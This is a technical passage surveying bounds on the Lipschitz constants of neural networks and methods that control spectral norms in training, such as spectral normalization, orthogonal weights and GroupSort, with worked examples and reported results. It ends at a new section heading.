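*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates how far the product of spectral norms overstates a network's Lipschitz constant. If the second singular value of each weight matrix is negligible, each activation layer multiplies the product by the largest possible value of |Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢ|. Here u is the leading left singular vector of the matrix before the layer, v is the leading right singular vector of the matrix after it, and each activation slope sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the slopes are 1 wherever uᵢvᵢ has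 one sign and 0 elsewhere. For two random directions in a wide layer, the absolute values of uᵢvᵢ add up to about 2/π, and each sign contributes half, so the factor is about 1/π, or 0.32. Under these assumptions, a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers has a product bound about π⁴, or 97, times too high.

The estimate of 1/π is a best case. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first, the theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.54 per activation layer, and if the ratio exceeds about 0.41, it guarantees no reduction. The largest singular values of a wide Gaussian matrix are nearly equal, so the theorem does not improve the bound for such matrices.

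The product bound is also loose because it uses only the steepest slope γ of the activation function, so with γ = 1 it has to cover the absolute value as well as ReLU. For example, the network f(x) = φ(x) + φ(−x) has one input, two hidden units and one output. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2. With the absolute value, f(x) = 2|x| and the bound is exact. With ReLU, f(x) = |x| and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute much of the looseness to the bound ignoring that the slopes of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are never negative.

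### The exact constant

A ReLU network is linear in each region of input space where the same units are on, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over these regions. A network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. They choose the weights so that the squared norm of the Jacobian is a convex quadratic function of the pattern. Maximizing such a function over a hypercube is a known NP-hard problem, so a fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would also solve that problem.

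Virmaux and Scaman's method, SeqLip, finds the worst slopes for each activation layer separately and multiplies the results. They tested it on trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer and only two inputs, where a search over a fine grid comes close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
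| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From 4 to 10 layers, the product bound grew almost 600-fold, while the measured constant grew less than threefold. At 10 layers, the SeqLip bound is 8 times smaller than the product bound but 144 times the measured constant. SeqLip still assumes that a single input can produce the worst activation pattern in every layer, and that the worst directions line up from layer to layer through the whole network.

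For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound was 3.6 × 10⁷, and SeqLip with approximations gave 5.5 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux left open how far the network's true Lipschitz constant lies below these figures.

### Bounds from semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use both ends of the slope range. If the input to a unit changes by p and its slope stays between 0 and 1, its output changes by some q between 0 and p, which means that q(p − q) ≥ 0. In the example f(x) = φ(x) + φ(−x), changing x by d changes the inputs of the two units by d and −d. Let their outputs change by a and b. Then a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and

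d² − (a + b)² = 2[a(d − a) + b(−d − b)] + (d − a + b)².

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output a + b changes by at most d, and the bound is 1 instead of 2.

The LipSDP method searches for such identities automatically. It multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight (2 in the example) and looks for the smallest ρ for which such an identity holds for all possible changes. This requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. The square root of ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

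The variant that needs the least computation uses one weight per layer, and a more accurate one uses one weight per neuron. A third adds an inequality for every pair of neurons, but that inequality is false. If two ReLU units, one on and one off, receive the same nonzero change d, their outputs change by d and 0, and the inequality would require −d² ≥ 0. Only the first two variants therefore give guaranteed bounds.

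Computing time rises steeply with width. On a nine-core computer, the method with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. For a network of 500 layers with 100 units each, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers, bounded each block and multiplied the results, which took about 12 minutes. Multiplying reintroduces the looseness of the product bound wherever two blocks meet.

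On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Its bounds came close to ‖Wᴸ ⋯ W¹‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which Fazlyab and colleagues treat as a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. With ReLU, the true constant can be smaller than this norm. The two-layer network described earlier, with weights I and −I, outputs zero everywhere, but the product of its matrices has norm 1. However, a bound that relies only on activation slopes lying between 0 and 1 can't be smaller than the norm, because it must also hold for identity activations, and a network with those has exactly this Lipschitz constant. LipSDP's bounds were therefore close to the best possible from the slope range alone, though the true constants of the ReLU networks may be lower still.

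Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation LipSDP needs. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and saves more computation in deeper networks. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the solver. It goes through the layers once, computes one spectral norm per layer, and passes on a matrix that records how the earlier layers stretch each direction. On the two-unit example it gives √2 ≈ 1.41, between the product bound of 2 and LipSDP's 1.

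ECLipsE-Fast sets a constant to 1, but Syed and Hu noticed that it could be anything between 0 and 2. In the example, setting it to 1.9 lowers the bound to 1.03. No rule gives the best constants for a deep network in advance, so Syed and Hu combine several such bounds. The combination improved on ECLipsE-Fast in their tests.

Tighter bounds matter most for robustness guarantees. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that a classifier cannot change its answer if the input moves by less than m/(√2 K), where m is the gap between its two highest scores and K is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. For AlexNet, the product bound and a gap of 10 give a guaranteed distance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small to be useful in practice.

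### Local and global constants

The bounds so far are global and hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur. The local Lipschitz constant at a single input is the spectral norm of the Jacobian there. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, prefer an empirical constant measured on the data for a given task, because the product bound takes no account of the data and because scaling up a whole ReLU network can raise the bound greatly without changing any classification.

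They also show that networks with the same product bound can behave differently when their weight matrices differ in stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖². For a square matrix of width n, the stable rank is n times the squared ratio of typical gain to worst-case gain. They trained two versions of ResNet-110, an image classifier, under the same limit on the product bound. In one version they also cut the stable ranks to 30 percent of their original values, and that version was much less sensitive to random noise in the input.

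*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network over a region of the input space. The algorithm finds which units are always on or always off in the region and marks the others as undecided. It bounds the Jacobian by letting each undecided unit's slope be anything from 0 to 1, then splits the region in two along the boundary where an undecided unit switches, and repeats. Each split tightens the bound, and the result is exact once no undecided units remain. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, so exact computation remains infeasible for large networks.

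### Measurements during training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, gave up tight bounds to study larger networks. They bounded the global Lipschitz constant from above by the product bound and from below by the largest Jacobian norm on the training data, since every measured Jacobian norm is a lower bound on that constant.

Their first networks have one hidden ReLU layer and classify MNIST1D, a small dataset of digit-like signals with 40 numbers each. Both bounds grew throughout training:

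| Width | Growth of lower bound | Growth of product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The initial weights are therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the trained network will be, even at a width of 65,536. The ratio between the two bounds hardly changed at width 256 and fell to a quarter of its initial value at width 65,536, so training did not make the product bound relatively looser in these two-matrix networks.

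The gap between the product bound and the largest measured Jacobian norm grew with depth. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of width 64 and fitted power laws to the results for two or more layers. After training, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, and the largest Jacobian norm as depth to the power 2.0. Before training, the bound rose slightly with depth while the largest Jacobian norm fell.

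In a toy problem, a network with two hidden layers of width 100 was trained to separate three overlapping clusters, using only 45 points in the plane. The largest Jacobian norm on the training points was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. A grid of one million points covering the square around the data, used to estimate the true maximum, gave 144.2. The training points therefore gave a value 6 percent too low, and the product bound was 2.7 times the grid maximum. The Jacobian norm was largest along the boundaries between classes, which run close to the training points.

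ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, has a far wider gap. Khromov and Singh trained it on ImageNet and measured Jacobians on 200,000 of the training images. The product bound was about 10²⁷ before training, and in the trained network it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. Their fitted curves imply that the product bound grew roughly 19-fold from epoch 60 to epoch 90, while the lower bound grew by a fifth. The gap comes partly from misaligned layers and partly from the factors that the bound includes for normalization layers and skip connections.

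### What a sampled maximum can miss

The largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs can be well below the true maximum. In the 10-layer networks of Scaman and Virmaux, the largest norm on the data was 10.0, while the grid search found 17.1. Simulated annealing, a randomized search for the maximum, found only 5.8. A grid search can reveal such misses when a network takes two input numbers, but it is infeasible for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528.

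Khromov and Singh checked how much the choice of images matters, using the smaller ResNet-18. They computed the Jacobian norm for all 1.2 million training images and found a maximum of about 279. In random subsets, the largest norm averaged 220 for 50,000 images, 235 for 100,000, 249 for 200,000 and 262 for 400,000. Each doubling added 13 to 15, with no sign of levelling off, so even the full training set probably understates the maximum over all natural images. This shortfall is small compared with the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the bound and the measured norm.

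They also looked for steeper points near the data. Averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms shifted the distribution of norms upwards by less than a factor of 2. In six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, attacks that perturb each image to mislead the classifier raised the maximum norm by at most 4 percent, and lowered it in three. This is weak evidence that there are no steeper points nearby, since such attacks look for points with high error, which need not have a steep slope. Random noise in the inputs also made little difference.

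All these checks stay close to the data, but the global constant may be determined by inputs elsewhere. In the earlier tanh network with weight 2, only inputs very close to 0 have large gradients, so a sample would almost certainly miss the maximum. Khromov and Singh are mainly interested in what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which covers the data distribution and its neighbourhood, and their evidence is good for that purpose. Their evidence cannot support a guarantee against an attacker who may choose any input.

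The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. Each ImageNet Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh estimate that calculating the Jacobians for every training image at one checkpoint takes almost as much computation as the whole training run.

### The spectral norm as a warning sign

Changes in the product bound can be informative even when its value is meaningless. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The product bound, the largest Jacobian norm and the test error all rose until the number of parameters roughly matched the number of training images, and then fell. The three don't always move together, however. In fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the product bound rose again at the largest widths. In another experiment, penalizing the largest Jacobian norm during training lowered the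 test error but left the product bound almost unchanged.

Training runs of large models sometimes fail when the error suddenly rises sharply. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several candidate warning signals in two failures they deliberately reproduced (*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*). One was a 12-layer GPT-2 language model trained in low precision, whose error exploded around step 11,000. The other was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, which failed around step 647 when they raised the learning rate fivefold.

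The spectral norm alone gave no usable threshold. A norm of 7.5 occurred in the stable GPT-2 run, while a norm of about 2.5 preceded the failure in the Qwen model. In GPT-2, the norm of an attention matrix in the second layer began to grow abnormally around step 8,000, but recognizing this required comparison with a stable run.

Their alternative, spectral alignment, is the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and the direction that its weight matrix stretches most. In the stable runs, the cosines for a batch of inputs were spread around zero. In the failing runs, most of them came to have the same sign. The mean cosine fell below −0.2 by step 6,671 in GPT-2, more than 4,000 steps before the explosion, and reached about −0.2 by step 76 in Qwen.

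When a matrix has a low stable rank, even slight alignment between the input and the matrix's most-stretched direction can greatly increase the output's length. A cosine of −0.2 puts only 4 percent of the input's squared length along that direction. But the GPT-2 matrix had a stable rank of about 9 at a width of 768, so its typical squared gain is only 9/768, or 1.2 percent, of its squared spectral norm. The 4 percent along the top direction therefore adds more than three times as much to the output's squared length as a random input of the same length would produce in total.

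Qiu and colleagues explain the signal with a theorem showing that when inputs align with the top direction, gradient descent increases the spectral norm, which strengthens the amplification. The proof covers ReLU networks without attention or normalization and assumes almost perfect alignment. The measured cosines are far from that, so the theorem does not account for the early stage at which the warning appears. The evidence comes from only two failures, in layers that Qiu and colleagues selected because their spectral norms had already behaved oddly. The false-alarm rate in healthy runs is unknown.

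### Large singular values and activation outliers

A second use of the spectral norm concerns activation outliers, single activations many times larger than the rest. They interfere with quantization, which stores a network's numbers in only a few bits to save memory and computation. One huge value stretches the scale so far that most ordinary values round to nearly the same number.

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, asked which part of a weight matrix produces the outliers. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of contributions, one per singular value. For the largest activation in each layer, they computed the share of the absolute total that comes from the largest singular value. They compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image encoders with the same architecture and increasingly extensive pre-training.

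| Model | Layer | Spectral norm | Share from the top singular value | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 | 3.06 | 5% | 14% |
| CLIP | 9 | 4.81 | 18% | 19% |
| SigLIP | 5 | 4.86 | 3% | 89% |
| SigLIP | 9 | 7.59 | 14% | 14% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 10.8 | 93% | 95% |
| SigLIP2 | 9 | 8.19 | 88% | 99% |

In SigLIP2, the top few singular values account for almost all of the outlier. Layer 9 of SigLIP has a norm nearly as large as SigLIP2's, but its top three singular values supply only 14 percent of it, so a large norm does not always come from a few singular values.

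Chavan and colleagues then added a penalty while fine-tuning SigLIP2 on ImageNet. It shrinks only the top one to three singular values, and only in layers where these dominate the largest activation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the spectral norm of layer 5 from 10.4 to 3.2 and its largest activation from 176 to 60. In layer 9, it reduced the norm from 7.9 to 3.9 and the largest activation from 1,166 to 615. In both layers, the largest activation shrank by nearly the same factor as the norm. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the comparison between models, although the penalty also changed other layers.

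Accuracy at full precision stayed at 85.0 percent. After quantization to 4 bits with ERQ, the best of three methods tested, accuracy was 73.0 percent with the penalty and 65.6 percent without it. At 5 bits with another method, RepQ-ViT, the penalty raised accuracy from 46 to 78 percent. The penalty did not help in every case, and with the third method both versions scored below 5 percent at 4 bits.

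Even so, the spectral norm did not predict the size of the outliers across layers. Before the penalty, layer 5 had a larger spectral norm than layer 9, but the largest activation in layer 9 was more than six times the largest in layer 5. After the penalty, the largest activation in layer 9 was still 615, and the top singular value accounted for only 9 percent of it.

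## Holding the spectral norm fixed during training

The penalty that Chavan and colleagues used is one of several ways to limit the spectral norm during training. Most of these methods need an estimate of the norm at every step, and calculating all the singular values of every weight matrix that often would take too long.

### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm with a few multiplications. It starts from any vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

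1. Multiply v by W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose Wᵀ and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.

The estimate is ‖Wv‖, the gain in the direction v. Before rescaling, one round multiplies the part of v along each principal input direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part along the most-stretched direction grows relative to the others. For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1.0), the squared singular values are 1.8 and 0.2, so each round shrinks the part along the less-stretched direction ninefold relative to the other.

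| Rounds | v | Estimate ‖Wv‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 1.334 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 1.3415 |
| Limit | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.3416 |

Power iteration finds the top singular direction slowly when the top two singular values are close. If the second is 99 percent of the first, the second direction's component shrinks by only about 2 percent per round relative to the first. The estimate of the norm is affected much less, because any mixture of those two directions has a gain within 1 percent of the maximum.

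During training, one round per step is usually enough. The weights change slowly, as Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) point out in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, so the vectors from the previous step are a good starting point for the next.

The power iteration estimate always approaches the norm from below, since no direction has a gain above ‖W‖. Dividing the example matrix by the first-round estimate leaves a norm of 1.0055, and 50 such layers have a product bound of 1.31 instead of 1. That hardly matters for training, but it invalidates a robustness guarantee that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, recommends Gram iteration for such guarantees because it approaches the norm from above. The spectral norm of WᵀW is ‖W‖², and the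 Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is an upper bound on ‖W‖. Repeated squaring tightens this bound. For the example, the successive bounds are 1.414, 1.346 and 1.3417. Each round multiplies whole matrices, so it takes far more computation than a round of power iteration.

### Spectral normalization

In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) used power iteration to stabilize GANs. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image. If the discriminator separates the two kinds of image perfectly, that gradient can be zero, and the generator then stops learning.

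Their remedy limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. Training adjusts a matrix W, but the layer multiplies its input by W/‖W‖, which has spectral norm 1. ReLU's Lipschitz constant γ is also 1, so the product bound for the whole network is 1. Dividing by ‖W‖ keeps the singular values in proportion, so in the example they change from 1.34 and 0.45 to 1 and 0.33.

The gradient has to pass through the division too. If G is the gradient with respect to the normalized matrix, the gradient with respect to W is

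(G − c·uvᵀ)/‖W‖,

where u and v are the vectors from power iteration and c is the sum of the entrywise products of G and W/‖W‖. This gradient is always perpendicular to W, because lengthening W does not change the normalized matrix. A plain gradient step therefore makes W longer, by Pythagoras, and as ‖W‖ grows the factor 1/‖W‖ makes later steps smaller.

Miyato and colleagues contrast spectral normalization with weight normalization, an earlier method that gives every row of the matrix length 1. With d rows, the squared singular values then add up to d. The matrix reaches its largest possible gain, √d, only if it has a single non-zero singular value, so training a discriminator to respond strongly pushes it toward using just one feature of its input. Fixing the spectral norm does not have this effect, because the other singular values can rise to the same level without lowering the largest.

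### Penalties and projections

An earlier method by Yoshida and Miyato (2017) adds a penalty on the spectral norm to the training error. For a penalty of (μ/2)‖W‖², the gradient is μ‖W‖uvᵀ, so the penalty shrinks only the largest singular value. The norm settles where the penalty balances the error gradient, rather than at a value chosen in advance. Miyato and colleagues stress that their own method differs by fixing the norm at a chosen value.

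Gouk and colleagues, in work first posted in 2018 and published in 2021, use a projection. After each update, they scale down any matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit until its norm equals the limit, and they leave the other matrices unchanged. With a limit of 1, a matrix of norm 3 shrinks to norm 1 and a matrix of norm 0.5 stays the same, whereas spectral normalization would double the second matrix to norm 1.

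### Orthogonal weight matrices

The methods so far control only the largest singular value. Orthogonal constraints push every singular value to 1, so the worst-case and typical gains of the matrix are equal. Parseval networks (Cisse et al., 2017) add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F², which is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty, with the right step size, is the same as a step of a much older algorithm, Björck orthogonalization:

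W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step of the iteration keeps the singular directions and replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. In the normalized example, the singular value of 1 stays at 1, and the other goes from 0.333 through 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.9985 to 1.0000. Near 1, each step turns an error e into about 1.5e². The iteration diverges if the starting matrix is too large, since a singular value of 2.5 becomes −4.06 and then keeps growing in magnitude. Practitioners therefore first rescale the matrix to norm 1 or less.

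The weight matrices in Parseval networks stay close to orthogonal, but this is not strictly guaranteed. The error gradient keeps moving them away from orthogonality, and computation limits training to a few corrective steps per update.

The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ of free parameters into an exactly orthogonal matrix, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ changes sign when transposed. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), the result has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. Trockman and Kolter (2021) train θ by ordinary gradient descent and compute the orthogonal matrix at every step. Vorontsov and colleagues apply the transform to the update instead, so each training step multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. Both versions require a matrix inverse at each step, and the computation time for the inverse grows with the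 cube of the width.

### Convolutions

A convolutional kernel has four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height h and width w. Miyato and colleagues flatten it into a matrix R with one row per output channel and normalize that. The convolution itself multiplies the whole image by a much larger matrix T, and Grishina and colleagues give bounds that relate the two:

‖R‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖R‖.

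R is the matrix that the convolution applies to one h × w patch of the image. An image can be blank outside a single patch, so T can lengthen some image at least as much as R lengthens a patch. For the upper bound, each pixel belongs to at most hw patches, so the patches' squared lengths add up to at most hw times the squared length of the image.

With 3 × 3 kernels, the true norm can be up to three times that of the flattened kernel. A single-channel kernel with nine weights of 1/3 reaches this limit, since its flattened norm is 1 but it triples a large constant image. For a kernel with one weight of 1 and eight zeros, both norms are 1. If ten layers are normalized by the flattened kernel, the bound from multiplying their true norms could therefore be anywhere between 1 and 59,049.

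Calculating ‖T‖ exactly takes more computation. If the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits T into one small matrix per frequency, and ‖T‖ is the largest of their spectral norms. A 224 × 224 image gives 50,176 of these matrices. Power iteration also works, with the convolution and its transpose in place of W and Wᵀ, but it also takes more computation as the image grows. Grishina and colleagues propose an upper bound that is faster to compute, depends only on the kernel, and is never more than √(hw) times the true norm.

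### How preventing explosion can cause vanishing

After spectral normalization, the worst-case gain of a matrix is 1, so its typical gain is at most 1. The gap between the two depends on the spread of the singular values. A large square Gaussian matrix has norm 2σ and typical gain σ, so dividing it by its norm leaves a typical gain of 1/2. ReLU then halves the mean squared signal, which reduces the gain to about 0.35 per layer. After 10 such layers, the signal has 0.00003 of its original length, and after 50 it has about 3 × 10⁻²³. The gradient shrinks by the same factor during backpropagation.

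He initialization uses the same matrices at a scale 2.83 times larger, which gives a typical gain of 1 and a product bound of 2.83 per layer. With Gaussian weights and ReLU, no single scale makes both the typical gain and the per-layer bound equal to 1. Spectral normalization keeps the bound at 1, which guarantees that the signal cannot explode, but at the start of training the signal typically shrinks from layer to layer.

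Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, examined both sides of this trade-off. For exploding gradients, they prove that if every weight matrix of a ReLU discriminator without biases has spectral norm at most 1, the gradient of its output with respect to any one weight matrix has norm at most ‖x‖, where x is the input, and the gradient with respect to all L matrices together has norm at most √L·‖x‖. The norm of each matrix's gradient is the norm of the signal entering that layer times the norm of the backward gradient. The first stays within ‖x‖, and the second starts at 1 and cannot grow. When they trained a GAN on MNIST without normalization, some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training, while with normalization all the gradients stayed within the bound.

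Limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant would not be enough for this result. That limit bounds the gradient with respect to the input, but the gradients with respect to the weights also depend on how the total gain is distributed across the layers.

They address vanishing by connecting spectral normalization to LeCun initialization, a 1998 rule that gives the weights of a layer with n inputs a variance of 1/n, so that each unit's output has about the same variance as its inputs. They prove that if the entries of an m × n matrix A are drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution with mean zero, each entry of A/‖A‖ has a variance of at most 1/max(m, n). This upper bound holds because the squared Frobenius norm of A/‖A‖ is the sum of at most min(m, n) nonzero squared singular values, none of them above 1. The entries all have the same distribution, so each accounts for 1/(mn)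 of the average squared Frobenius norm, which is at most min(m, n)/(mn) = 1/max(m, n).

In a square layer, max(m, n) is the number of inputs, so the upper limit on the variance equals LeCun's variance. For a large square Gaussian matrix, the actual variance is 1/(4n), a quarter of LeCun's, which again gives a typical gain of 1/2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives the right order of magnitude but does not determine the constant.

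### The two convolution versions compared

That constant affects training. Lin and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of normalization. With the flattened kernel, as in the original method, the gradients stayed stable. With the true norm of the convolution, which is mathematically stricter, the gradients vanished and the images were worse. The researchers suspected that the stricter version divides by too large a number, and tested this by multiplying its normalized weights by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.75, the gradients, the weight variances and the inception score (a measure of image quality, where higher is better) all came close to those of the flattened version.

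The Gaussian rule predicts a gap of about this size. A Gaussian matrix with m rows, n columns and entries of standard deviation s has norm close to s(√m + √n). A 3 × 3 kernel with 128 input and 128 output channels flattens to a 128 × 1,152 matrix, whose norm is about 45s. The true convolution has a norm of about 68s and a typical gain of 34s. Dividing the weights by the flattened norm gives a typical gain of 0.75, while dividing by the true norm gives 0.5. After ten layers with ReLU, the signal keeps about 0.2 percent of its length in the first case and 0.003 percent in the second. The true norm is about 1.5 times the flattened norm, compared with the factor of 1.75 that worked best in the experiment, which used trained weights and other kernel shapes.

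The flattened version is therefore a poorer Lipschitz constraint but a better default for training, in both cases because it constrains less. Lin and colleagues then averaged the norms of two different flattenings and added an adjustable scaling factor, which raised the inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.12 to 7.54. On ImageNet, the averaged version collapsed to 1.77 without the scaling factor but reached 13.23 with it, slightly above the 12.84 of ordinary spectral normalization. They also found two separate ranges of good scaling factors, which neither their theory nor the classical initialization rules explain, and they say that controlling gradients is probably not the only reason spectral normalization helps GANs.

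### Rescaling layers without changing the function

In a ReLU network, the norm of an individual layer is partly arbitrary. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, a positive factor applied to one weight matrix carries through to the later layers. Lin and colleagues use this to prove that a network without biases computes exactly the same function after its weight matrices are multiplied by positive factors c₁, …, c_L whose product is 1. The argument also works with biases if each one is multiplied by the product of the factors up to and including its layer.

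A layer of norm 10 followed by one of norm 0.1 can thus compute the same function as two layers of norm 1, even though the first pair expands signals and then contracts them. Rescaling changes the individual norms but not their product. Tanh and sigmoid lack this symmetry because larger inputs push them onto the flat parts of their curves.

Rescaling changes training because multiplying a matrix by c divides its gradient by c. If two layers each have a gradient of length 1, the combined gradient has length 1.41. Rescaling the layers by 10 and 0.1 changes their gradient lengths to 0.1 and 10, and the combined length to about 10. For a fixed product of factors, the combined gradient is shortest when all layers have gradients of equal length.

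Lin and colleagues prove that this happens when all spectral norms are equal, provided the layers' gradient lengths are inversely proportional to their norms. They were approximately so in a GAN with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, which supports the usual practice of giving every layer the same norm.

### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal weights remove the factor of 1/2 that comes from the spread of singular values, but ReLU still multiplies signal length by 0.71 per layer. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the entries of a vector into small groups and sorts each group in descending order. Sorting only reorders entries, so it preserves the length of every signal, and its Jacobian preserves the length of every small difference and gradient.

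| Weights | Activation | Product bound per layer | Typical gain per layer | Length left after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, He initialization | ReLU | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, divided by the norm | ReLU | 1 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Gaussian, divided by the norm | GroupSort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Orthogonal | GroupSort | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anil and colleagues also show that ReLU limits what a norm-constrained network can represent. If every matrix has norm at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, a ReLU network must be linear, which rules out |x|. The usual ReLU version of |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two matrices of norm √2, and scaling them down to norm 1 gives |x|/2. GroupSort can represent |x| exactly with two matrices of norm 1. The first matrix turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and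 the second matrix subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

They prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues add that the proof measures distance by the largest entry, and that it is not obvious how to extend it to Euclidean distance, which the spectral norm controls. They also cite a result by Murari and colleagues (2025) that weakens the case against ReLU. It shows that ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can also recover the full range of these functions if their layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both results apply to networks with a single output.

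Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, object to the constraint itself. Requiring every matrix to have norm at most 1 excludes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), although that network's Lipschitz constant is 1. They construct what they call sandwich layers,

√2·Aᵀ Ψ φ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and a Cayley transform supplies A and B. The condition on A and B generalizes the fact that if a² + b² = 1, then 2ab is at most 1. Networks of such layers cover exactly those that pass the LipSDP test of Fazlyab and colleagues, including this one. In the equivalent ordinary network, single matrices, and even the product of their norms, can exceed 1 while the whole network stays non-expansive.

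### Letting singular values stray from 1

Vorontsov and colleagues found on a copying task that networks can learn faster when their weight matrices may deviate somewhat from exact orthogonality, and they also tested this on real data. Some of their recurrent tanh networks read the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit one at a time, in order or in a fixed shuffled order, and then named the digit. Others predicted the next character in newspaper sentences. The margin μ again keeps all singular values between 1 − μ and 1 + μ.

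| Margin μ | Digits, in order | Digits, shuffled | Characters, bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 83.6% | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 89.6% | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.24 |
| 1 | 93.8% | 90.8% | 2.36 |
| none, orthogonal start | 93.2% | 90.5% | 2.34 |
| none, ordinary random start | 66.7% | 79.3% | 2.34 |

Strict orthogonality lowered accuracy on the ordered digits by 17 points. Removing the constraint lowered accuracy only a little if the weights started out orthogonal, so on this task the starting point mattered more than the constraint. On text, tighter margins did better for sentences of up to 300 characters, but looser margins did better for sentences of up to 75 characters, with 2.04 bits at margin 100 and 2.16 at margin 0. An LSTM beat all of these networks on every task.

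On the digit tasks, the mean singular value drifted up to about 1.05, which Vorontsov and colleagues interpret as compensation for tanh shrinking the signal. They checked this by multiplying the input to tanh by 1.05 in a strictly orthogonal network, which then nearly matched the best accuracy. Much of the orthogonal network's handicap therefore came from its overall scale, not from the lack of freedom in individual singular values. The networks trained well even though, with γ = 1, a norm of 1.05 gives a product bound of about 4 × 10¹⁶ over 784 steps.

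Vorontsov and colleagues found a similar effect with a different activation function, OPLU, which replaces each pair of entries with their maximum and minimum and is therefore GroupSort with groups of two. OPLU gave the same results as no activation function on the copying task, and accuracy on the shuffled digits exceeded 90 percent at every margin.

### Networks with a guaranteed constant

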